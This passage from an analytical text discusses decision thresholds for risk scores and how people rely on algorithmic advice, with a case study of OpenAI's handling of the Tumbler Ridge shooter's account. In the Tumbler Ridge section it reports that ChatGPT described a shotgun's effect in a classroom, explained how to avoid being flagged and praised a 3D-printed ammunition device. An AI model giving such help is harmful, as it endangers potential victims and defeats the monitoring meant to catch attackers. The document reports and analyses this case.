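If *B* is 50 times *C*, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. At that probability, 50 of every 51 interventions are needless, and the one that is needed offsets the other 50. So a team can be right to act on flags that are nearly always wrong. If *B* and *C* are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, the standard in Meehl and Rosen's army example.

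Under the 2 percent rule, a mediocre tool used on reported people is more useful to the police than a very accurate one used on the whole city. A tool no better than ODARA would flag 5 of the 10 attackers among the reported people and about 149 of the other 990. About 3 percent of those flagged would be attackers, so the police should visit everyone flagged. They should not visit people flagged in a search of the whole city, even with the tool that has a specificity of 99.9 percent.

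The threshold also depends on the response. For a phone call to a student's parents, *B* might be 500 times *C*, so the threshold would be 0.2 percent. Detention does far more harm to a harmless person, so it needs a much higher probability. Working backwards from a threshold shows the values it implies. If New Jersey's 53 percent mark for seeking detention is treated as a cut-off, it implies that detaining a harmless man does slightly more harm than detaining a dangerous man does good.

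The rule requires a calibrated probability, and attacks are too rare for anyone to check calibration properly. The rule also considers each case separately, as if staff time were unlimited. At four hours a visit, seeing the 10,009 people flagged in the first row of the table would take more than 20 officers a full year, while the Los Angeles threat assessment unit had five detectives.

### Risk is not the same as benefit

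The rule assumes that an intervention works whenever the person is dangerous. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) object in *Triage Score* that a risk score predicts only what will happen if officials do nothing, not whether intervening would change that. They divide people into four types by what would happen with and without intervention. Their example is defendants whom a judge either releases or orders to pay cash bail, but the types apply equally well to police visits.

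| Type | If nobody intervenes | If someone intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No harm | No harm |
| Preventable | Harm | No harm |
| Hopeless | Harm | Harm |
| Backlash | No harm | Harm |

A risk score estimates the share of people who would cause harm without an intervention, whether or not an intervention would stop them. The harm an intervention prevents depends instead on the share of people it would stop minus the share it would provoke into causing harm.

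Two invented groups of 100 men each show the difference. In the first, 15 men are preventable cases, 5 are hopeless cases and 3 are backlash cases, so visiting all 100 men prevents a net 12 attacks. In the second, 4 are preventable, 16 are hopeless and 6 are backlash cases, perhaps because the men distrust the police and a visit enrages them. Visiting everyone in this group causes a net 2 extra attacks. A calibrated risk score could still give every man in both groups 20 percent, because 20 men in each group would attack without a visit.

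The threshold can take account of this. If *H* is the harm done by an attack and *K* is the cost of any intervention, needed or not, then intervening is worthwhile when

P(preventable) − P(backlash) > *K*/*H*

If every dangerous person can be stopped and there are no backlash cases, this becomes the earlier rule, with *C* equal to *K* and *B* equal to *H* − *K*.

Imai and colleagues define a triage score as the probability of each type given a person's recorded facts. Officials then decide how good or bad each decision is for each type. They can include regret, for example by treating bail as worse for a safe defendant than for a preventable one, although neither is arrested afterwards. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that with only two decisions and two outcomes, officials can represent the same preferences by assigning a value to each combination of decision and outcome. For a yes-or-no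 decision, then, most of the triage score's practical value comes from estimating what happens after an intervention, which a risk score leaves out.

That is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe a person's type. Imai and colleagues get around this by requiring the value of a decision to be the sum of two separate amounts, one for what actually happened and one for what would have happened under the alternative. Researchers can then estimate a policy's average value without knowing anyone's type, if they have all the information that affected both the decisions and the outcomes. In data from a Utah trial, the best policy changed substantially with the values Imai and colleagues chose. They do not build a triage score for any setting.

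With ten attackers in a million people, researchers would never see enough attacks, with or without police visits, to measure even the average effect of a visit. A threat assessment team has to judge the likely effect of a visit or other help from the case itself. For example, it might ask whether a man who has just lost his job would calm down if someone helped him find another, or whether he would take a police visit as one more humiliation.

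### What rarity does to reviewers

Agencies usually have someone check a flag before they act on it. People doing such checks are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare.

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. When tools were rare, they also stopped searching sooner, often before they could have found a typical target.

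Some of the misses may have happened because people pressed "no" out of habit. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let volunteers correct their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. But Wolfe's laboratory later found that volunteers searching luggage-like pictures still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. The effect also appears in skilled work. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over several months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers, compared with 12 percent when radiologists read the same images in a test where half showed cancer.

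Wolfe's later experiments suggest that people who seldom see a target keep the ability to recognise it but become more willing to answer "no". This makes sense for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, since "no" is nearly always correct, but it is a bad strategy when a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm.

Frequent false alarms can also make people less likely to respond. In 1995 James Bliss and two colleagues gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, some of them false. Most of the students responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were genuine, so when a quarter of the alarms were genuine, they responded to about a quarter of them. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. In 2014 Barbara Drew and her colleagues counted more than 2.5 million monitor alarms in 31 days in the intensive care units of one American hospital. They checked 12,671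 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89 percent were false.

A reviewer who reads 50 flags a day from the first search of the city will see an attacker about once every 22 working days. The tool flagged 9 of the 10 attackers, but if she misses 30 percent of those 9, the same share of targets that Wolfe's volunteers missed, she will find only about 6. Wolfe's volunteers searched pictures rather than reading accounts of people's behaviour, so the real loss could be smaller or larger.

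### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has to find potential attackers among hundreds of millions of users. In June 2025 its systems flagged one of them, Jesse Van Rootselaar. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia, and then killed herself. She shot her mother and stepbrother at home before attacking a school, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*.

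O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, that an automated system had detected the account and that staff had then reviewed it. The staff had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). OpenAI told the broadcaster that it tries not to over-enforce its policies because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns. Both are part of *C* in the threshold formula.

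Press reports describe more disagreement than O'Leary's letter does. The Wall Street Journal, relying on anonymous sources, reported that the user had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Some of them wanted to, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Israel National News' summary of the same report, *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. If that is accurate, the reviewers noticed the case and took it seriously, but it fell below the threshold, which is not the kind of miss that Wolfe studied.

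#### Judging the decision without hindsight

Conversations published later make the danger look obvious, but they count against the June decision only if the reviewers had them in June. According to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026), the magazine Mother Jones published conversations in September and November 2026 in which ChatGPT described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom, explained how to avoid being flagged, and praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed. O'Leary disclosed that Van Rootselaar had also used a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

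Outsiders have struggled to find out what the reviewers saw. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports the complaint British Columbia's attorney general made as the province sued OpenAI in California. OpenAI also went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). It has since failed to keep the conversations sealed (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*).

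Whether the decision was reasonable depends on how many other accounts looked equally worrying. O'Leary gave no figure, so even the full conversations would not be enough to judge it. If 5,000 accounts a year look like this one and one of them belongs to a future attacker, the probability is 0.02 percent. That is far below a threshold of 2 percent, and referring all of them would send the police to 4,999 people who posed no threat of attack. If only 20 accounts a year look like it, and one still belongs to a future attacker, the probability is 5 percent and the police should hear about all 20. A debate among a dozen employees suggests that the case was unusual, but it is weak evidence of how unusual.

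Some criticisms of the decision do not depend on hindsight. OpenAI required the risk to be imminent, but an attack in seven months does as much harm as one next week. Waiting is sensible if someone can keep watching and act later. By banning the account, OpenAI lost the ability to monitor the user unless it could recognise her when she came back, and it did not recognise her.

The company also had only part of the evidence. The police had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, Castanet reported, and Israel National News added that they had temporarily removed firearms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the conversations alone made the probability 0.5 percent and that what the police knew multiplied the odds by five. The probability would then be about 2.5 percent. A company that judges only the conversation will understate the risk from people the police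 already have reason to worry about.

#### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months ago", with advice from mental health, behavioural and police experts. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to consider a referral. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reported that the company had not answered when asked exactly when it made the change. If it made the change before the shooting, it evidently did not refer the banned account under the new criteria until it was too late. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that Solomon asked OpenAI in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

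O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff read the conversation in context and look for patterns over time. They pass a small number of cases on for deeper investigation using structured criteria, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk. Each stage should raise the share of real threats among the remaining cases, as reporting does for a school.

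O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. This shows that the new criteria are looser, but it doesn't show that they are better, because a rule to refer every user who mentions a gun would also have caught the account. To compare the old and new criteria, outsiders would need to know how many people OpenAI now refers and how many of them the police consider dangerous. The company gave neither number in the letter or the April statement.

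People also disagree about who should set the threshold. Global News reported that David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called for a national standard because companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that OpenAI has argued in the lawsuits over the shooting that courts should not hold it to psychotherapists' duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats.

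Eby also said that the shooting could have been prevented. Officers who received the conversations might have prevented it by searching the home again or finding her treatment. But police had already been to the home, and the killings came months after the ban. Nobody can tell whether Van Rootselaar was a preventable or a hopeless case in Imai and colleagues' sense. A referral would at least have given one agency both the conversations and the history of police visits.

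## When does using a score become overreliance?

A reviewer who checks flags or an officer who reads a risk score overrelies on the score when they give it more weight than its accuracy and their own information warrant, and underrelies on it when they give it less. Asking people how much they trust a tool does not measure either one, because someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. Researchers therefore need to compare what people did with a score to what they should have done.

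### Following and overriding

When every prediction is a yes or no, there are four possible results. Suppose two officers see a tool's predictions for the same 100 men. The tool is right about 70, and each officer follows its prediction for 80.

| Result | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the tool when it is right | 62 | 55 |
| Follows the tool when it is wrong (overreliance) | 18 | 25 |
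| Overrides the tool when it is right (underreliance) | 8 | 15 |
| Overrides the tool when it is wrong | 12 | 5 |
| Correct predictions | 74 | 60 |

Both officers agree with the tool 80 percent of the time, but the first does better than the tool alone and the second does much worse. We therefore can't tell from an agreement rate alone whether people are using a score well. Even high agreement may not mean the score influenced anyone, because an officer who reads the same record may reach the same conclusion without it.

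Many experiments deal with this second problem by asking for a prediction before and after people see the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the advice. The weight of advice is for answers on a scale:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer)/(advice − first answer)

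If an officer puts a man's risk at 20 percent, sees a score of 60 percent and settles on 40, she has given the score a weight of 0.5, because she moved half of the way towards it. A weight of 0 means she ignored the score, and 1 means she adopted it. The weight does not show how far she should have moved.

Researchers also define "overreliance" differently. If a person starts with the wrong answer, sees correct advice and switches, most would call this good use of the advice. But *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a school of thought, called technology dominance, that labels it "beneficial over-reliance". In two of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the researchers took this view, so a reader comparing rates of overreliance has to check what each team counted.

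### Comparing people with an ideal user

Counting a user's errors by type can suggest that she should rely on a tool less when she would do better by relying on it more. Suppose a tool is right 90 times in 100, and its user accepts 8 of its 10 mistakes and rejects 5 of its 90 correct predictions. Eight of her 13 errors come from accepting bad predictions, which looks like overreliance, but she is right 87 times and would have been right 90 times if she had accepted every prediction.

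Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a definition that avoids this contradiction. They look only at cases in which the person's own prediction differs from the tool's, because in all other cases nobody can distinguish following from agreeing:

reliance level = P(final decision matches the tool | the tool and the person's own prediction differ)

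They then imagine an ideal user who sees both predictions and the facts of the case, knows how often each prediction is right in cases of that kind, and always picks the one more likely to be right. The appropriate level of reliance is how often she would follow the tool. A real person overrelies if he follows it more often than that.

In an invented example, an officer and a tool disagree about 100 men, so exactly one of them is right about each. For 80 of the men, the officer knows nothing beyond the record, and the tool is right 75 percent of the time. For the other 20, a victim has told her something important that the tool does not use, and it is right only 20 percent of the time. Always following the tool would give 64 correct predictions. The ideal user follows it for the 80 and overrides it for the 20, which gives 76. The table compares this ideal user with two real officers.

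| User | Times she follows the tool | Correct predictions | Lost by following too often | Lost by choosing the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal user | 80 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Officer who overrides too rarely | 90 | 70 | 6 | 0 |
| Officer who overrides the wrong cases | 80 | 54 | 0 | 22 |

The first officer has special information about 20 men but overrides the tool for only 10 of them. She overrelies on the tool, but she still does better than it would alone. The second officer's reliance level is perfect, since she overrides the tool exactly as often as the ideal user. But she does so for 20 men about whom she knows nothing extra, perhaps because they seemed sullen, so her results are very poor.

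Guo and colleagues call the first loss reliance loss and the second discrimination loss, because the second comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. They divide each by the most an ideal user could gain over the better of two simple policies, always following the tool or never following it. Here, that maximum gain is 12 correct predictions.

They applied the method to a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had made people rely on the system too much. Participants did follow it more often than the ideal user would have, but this reduced their performance very little compared with accepting its advice on questions where they should have rejected it. Telling such people to be more sceptical in general would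 do little good, because they mainly need help recognising which answers to doubt.

### New evidence and old evidence

A score of 20 percent is neither right nor wrong about one man, so instead of judging whether it is correct, an officer has to decide how far her own information should change it.

Suppose a tool is calibrated and 1,000 men have a score of 20 percent, so 200 of them will assault a partner again. Of those 200, 60 (30 percent) have recently bought a pistol, compared with 80 (10 percent) of the other 800. Men who will assault again are therefore three times as likely to have bought one. Of the 140 men who bought a pistol, 60 (43 percent) will assault again. The odds formula used earlier for rare attacks gives the same answer. Odds of 0.25 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 3 are 0.75, which is a probability of 43 percent.

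If the tool has no item for guns, the officer should raise her estimate from 20 to 43 percent. If she stays at 20 because that is the number on the form, she is overrelying on the score.

Now suppose the fact is an earlier assault in a police report, which the tool already uses. Without the assault, the man's score would have been about 8 percent. The assault tripled the odds and raised the score to 20 percent. An officer who triples the odds again counts the assault twice and arrives at 43 percent, when the right answer is still close to 20. If she stays at 20, she may be slightly off, because a simple checklist gives each item a fixed number of points and an earlier assault may deserve slightly more or fewer. But she has no reason to double the estimate, and doing so is underreliance.

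The likelihood ratio therefore has to compare dangerous and harmless men who have the same score. Many facts partly overlap with what the score already counts. A neighbour may say that the man is often violent, for example, which adds something to an old police report but also repeats some of it. If neighbours say this only 1.5 times as often about dangerous men as about harmless men with the same score, the estimate should rise to about 27 percent.

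Double counting can also make an officer too sure of herself. She reads a man's long record, decides that he is dangerous, and then sees a high score. The score feels like a second opinion, but if the tool used the same record, it adds much less evidence than an independent opinion would. To avoid either mistake, she has to know which facts the tool uses.

### Missing events and following bad advice

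Psychologists who study automation bias divide it into two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss something because the system did not report it. They make a commission error when they do what the system recommends despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed both forms of overreliance in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that announced most events. When the aid did not announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students often took it, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

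In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation bias and concluded that both experts and novices show it, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They attributed it to attention, explaining that people doing several things at once stop checking the part of the job that the machine seems to be handling.

An officer would make an omission error if she filed a low ODARA score without asking about guns, which the form leaves out.

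*AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes what looks like a commission error. In July 2025, officers arrested a woman in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota after a face-recognition program picked her out. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but she stayed in jail until a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. The program's manufacturer said that police must corroborate a match independently, but it is unclear how much corroboration anyone did. This single case does not show how common such errors are.

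In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of those ratings wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the images correctly when the advice was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Nobody rated the images without advice, so some of these mistakes might have happened anyway. Still, the 60-point drop among the least experienced is hard to explain unless the advice misled many of them.

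### Anchoring on a number

People's estimates tend to drift towards any number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring. In 2006 Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked German legal professionals to roll a pair of loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a 3 gave her about five months on average, and those who rolled a 9 gave her about eight.

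Unlike a roll of the dice, a risk score carries information, so an officer who moves her estimate towards it may be right to do so. Anchoring explains only any movement beyond what that information justifies. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton looked for this extra movement in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021). They recruited lay people online to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. One group saw the tool's estimate along with the defendant's profile. The other made a prediction first, then saw the estimate and could revise.

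The two groups did not clearly differ in accuracy, AUC or either kind of error. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who had predicted first came closer to the appropriate level of reliance, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the tool. So anchoring probably had some effect on how much weight people gave the tool, but it did little visible harm to their predictions.

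### Better tools and less effort

People may also rely on a tool because checking it takes work. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a recruiter who can either accept a tool's estimate of an applicant or make the effort to investigate and learn the truth. Suppose she thinks the effort is worthwhile only if relying on the tool would leave more than a 10 percent chance of error. She will then investigate only when the tool's probability that the applicant is good lies between 10 and 90 percent. As the tool improves, more of its estimates fall outside that range, so she investigates fewer applicants. Her overall accuracy can fall, because the tool is still wrong about some of the people she no longer checks.

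He tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters, each of whom judged whether 44 applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He gave each recruiter an almost perfect tool, one that was right about 85 percent of the time, one that was right about 75 percent of the time, or no tool. The recruiters knew how accurate their tool was and practised with feedback on the first 12 applicants. The table shows approximate results for the other 32.

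| Tool | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' correct decisions | Time per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker tool worked harder and did at least as well as those with the better one. Dell'Acqua concludes that a better tool can produce worse decisions, but the evidence is thin. The difference in correct decisions was small enough to be chance. On a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker tool did better, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Recruiters with the better tool also spent about as long on each applicant as those with no tool, so it is more accurate to say that the weaker tool increased effort than that the better one reduced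 it.

The same figures are strong evidence of underreliance. Recruiters with the better tool were right 74 percent of the time, but would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had always followed it. If these averages are roughly correct, for every 100 applicants the recruiters accepted about 7 wrong recommendations and rejected about 18 right ones. Even recruiters who knew their tool was right more than 99 percent of the time overrode it for about 15 applicants in 100, and nearly all of these overrides must have been mistakes.

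### When it is costly to disagree

An official may follow a recommendation she thinks is wrong to protect herself from the consequences of overriding it. If she releases a man against advice and he attacks someone, the file will show that she was warned. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. They treat the recommendation as a default, and departing from it carries an added penalty if the decision turns out badly.

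Let *a* be the harm of jailing a man who would have done nothing, *b* the harm of releasing a man who goes on to offend, and *d* the extra cost to the judge if she released him against a recommendation to jail. After such a recommendation, she jails him when his risk is above

*a*/(*a* + *b* + *d*)

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, a judge with no personal stake jails anyone whose risk is above 20 percent. If *d* is 5, a judge's threshold falls to 10 percent after a recommendation to jail. She may consider everything, including the recommendation, and correctly estimate a man's risk at 15 percent. She still jails him, and what she learned in the courtroom has no effect on the decision.

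The model also allows for an extra penalty in the opposite case, when a judge jails a man whom the tool recommended releasing and who would have been harmless. In practice this penalty is probably smaller, because nobody finds out what a jailed man would have done. The pressure to follow the tool's advice should therefore be strongest when the advice is to jail someone.

McLaughlin and Spiess offer a theory and no experiment, but the theory matters for choosing a remedy. Training a judge in statistics helps if she relies too heavily on the score because she misunderstands it, but not if she understands it and fears bad press.

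### Why people also ignore good advice

Other experiments show people rejecting algorithms that would have helped them. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose whether a statistical model or a human would make a set of forecasts, and paid them more if the forecasts were accurate. One experiment used forecasts of how well business students would do. Most people who had not seen the model make forecasts chose it, but most who had seen its forecasts, including some bad ones, chose the human, even when they had seen the model do better. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

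In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same number, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from other people. On average, the first group moved 45% of the way from their original guess to the advice, and the second group moved 30%.

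These findings conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake, while Logg's had not. People seem to expect a machine to be nearly perfect, so they forgive its errors less easily than a person's. Logg and her colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's answer and their own, as an officer does when she considers an override. National security professionals gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

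People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still rely on it too little. The advice about the man's weight was almost exactly right, so even those who thought it came from an algorithm would have been more accurate if they had moved further towards it.

Studies of automation bias put people in a different position from Logg's participants. Students in the flight simulator had several tasks at once, and an aid monitored the gauges for them. Logg's participants had one question and had already formed an opinion about it. The same officer might accept a score too readily or dismiss it, depending on her situation. At the end of a busy shift, she may file a low score without checking anything. After an hour with a frightened victim, she has her own view and may dismiss the same score. She may also distrust the tool for years after one man with a low score kills someone,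 because the news covers that case and not the many men the tool scored correctly.

### Experiments with defendants' risk scores

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied how people use a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. They built a tool from records of 47,141 released defendants, using age, type of offence, and criminal and court history. It was well calibrated, and its AUC of 0.67 was similar to those of tools used in American courts. They recruited 554 lay people online. Each read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested if released. Participants were paid more for more accurate estimates. A control group saw only the profiles, while the other participants also saw the tool's score.

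People who saw the score predicted better than the control group, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note in their review, but worse than the tool. They would have earned more by copying it. The profiles contained only the facts the tool used plus the defendant's race and sex, so participants had almost no private information, and an ideal user in this experiment would hardly ever have departed from the score. A judge with private information may have better reasons to do so.

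Participants also tended to do worse the more confident they were, and their opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

To measure the score's influence, Green and Chen compared the two groups' average estimates for each defendant. If the control group's estimate was 30 percent, the score was 50 percent and the estimate of the group shown the score was 40 percent, the influence was 0.5. When the score was higher than the control group's estimate, its influence was 25.9 percent stronger for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4 percent more likely to estimate a risk above the score if the defendant was black. Neither difference would show up in an average level of reliance or in a test of the tool alone.

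Scores may also change what people care about. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the summary of a talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, reports that participants in experiments became more averse to risk when they saw a score. A judge affected in this way might predict more accurately and still jail more people, because the score made her focus more on danger and less on the harm that jail does.

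Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, also studied decisions about bail and jail. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, their participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing a tool's advice. Whether that is a low rate of adoption depends on how often people and the tool disagreed. If they disagreed in 30 of every 100 cases, people adopted the advice in 23 percent of disagreements, which would suggest that they largely ignored the tool. If they disagreed in only 10, people adopted it in 70 percent of disagreements, which would suggest that they usually deferred to it.

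*Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* argues that experiments with lay people recruited online are a poor guide to the courts. Most research on reliance has a similar limitation, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of overreliance in the courts studied so far.

### Wrong advice from language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give advice in fluent prose and include reasons for it, so a wrong answer can look carefully thought out. Researchers have begun to test how professionals respond to such mistakes, mostly in medicine.

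In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed patients in six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The training evidently did not fully protect doctors from bad advice. But the trial had no group without advice, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

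In a 2023 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and eight colleagues gave consultants at the Boston Consulting Group a business problem designed so that the language model GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. About 84 percent of consultants working without the model solved the problem, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those who used it. Using the model clearly caused some consultants to miss an answer they would have found alone.

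Professionals can also get too little from a good model. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues reported a trial in which 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those without it scored 74. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some of this gap may come from the prompts, since the researchers wrote the model's carefully and the doctors wrote their own. But many doctors apparently had access to a better answer than theirs and did not use it.

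Whether people gain or lose overall depends on how often the model is wrong. In 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave reported experiments in which people solved reasoning puzzles and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than among people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. At those rates, having the chatbot would raise overall accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5 percent of the time. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equal. An officer who uses a chatbot to assess stalkers could make fewer mistakes in total and still do more harm, if the remaining mistakes are failures to identify men who go on to attack.

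## How much do scores change what officials decide?

Judges and child protection workers have habits, superiors and legal duties, unlike the novices in most experiments on reliance. In a brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) explain that reformers hope risk tools will standardise decisions and keep jail for the most dangerous people, but that the results depend on how judges use the tools.

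### Kentucky: a prediction and a recommendation

In Kentucky, judges usually set bail in a few minutes over the telephone. A court employee interviews the arrested person, works out a risk level and calls a judge, who decides whether the person must pay money to leave jail. In June 2011 a state law began requiring judges to consider the risk level.

Megan Stevenson, then a law professor at George Mason University, studied the results in 2018. In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways". She also found that the number of people who left jail before trial rose only slightly, probably because many of those released without bail would otherwise have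 paid it.

The law also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for people at high risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) was able to separate the effect of this recommendation from the effect of the prediction because risk levels calculated in the same way had been available to judges for several months before the law.

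Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The rate of release without money bail started at 31 percent for low- and moderate-risk cases and rose 15 percentage points more for them than for high-risk cases.

A second estimate compares people just below and just above the cut-off for high risk, which was 14 points on a checklist with a maximum of 24. Before the law, judges were 6.1 percentage points more likely to release people just below the cut-off without money bail, partly because of the different labels and partly because more of the people above it had a previous felony conviction. After the law, people just below the cut-off also had a recommendation in their favour, and the gap was 13.7 points. The recommendation therefore accounts for 7.6 points, a large effect given that judges released only 16 percent of people just above the cut-off without money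 bail. Some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the law made their use mandatory. Albright estimates that allowing for this lowers the effect to 6.2 points.

A judge who already knows that a man is at moderate risk learns nothing about him from a recommendation to release him. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation still influences her because it protects her from blame. If the man attacks someone, she can say that she followed the legislature's rule. McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which officials face an extra penalty for mistakes made against advice, predicts this behaviour. But the data fit other explanations too. Judges may have felt bound by what the legislature wanted, or found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

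Despite the recommendation, judges required money bail in about half of the low- and moderate-risk cases. The legislature had asked for a very large change, since the recommendation covered 90 percent of all defendants and judges had previously released only 32 percent without money bail. Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who saw more black defendants responded to it less.

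### Virginia: when judges want something else

Virginia introduced a risk score in 2003 for sentencing people convicted of certain non-violent crimes, such as theft and drug offences. The state recommended that those with low scores receive an alternative to prison or jail. In 2024 Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac reported that the scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences than before to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

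One reason was that judges kept giving young defendants lighter sentences despite their high risk scores. The tool gave young people high scores because youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider a 19-year-old less blameworthy than a 40-year-old who commits the same theft. Their leniency need not mean that they predicted badly, since a sentence depends on more than risk.

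That defence does not apply to every departure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges were also more lenient than the tool recommended towards people who were married or employed, and harsher towards black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the recommendations, fewer people would have gone to prison and slightly more people would have reoffended. This estimate is tentative because of selective labels. It assumes that people in prison would, if released, have behaved like released people with the same score.

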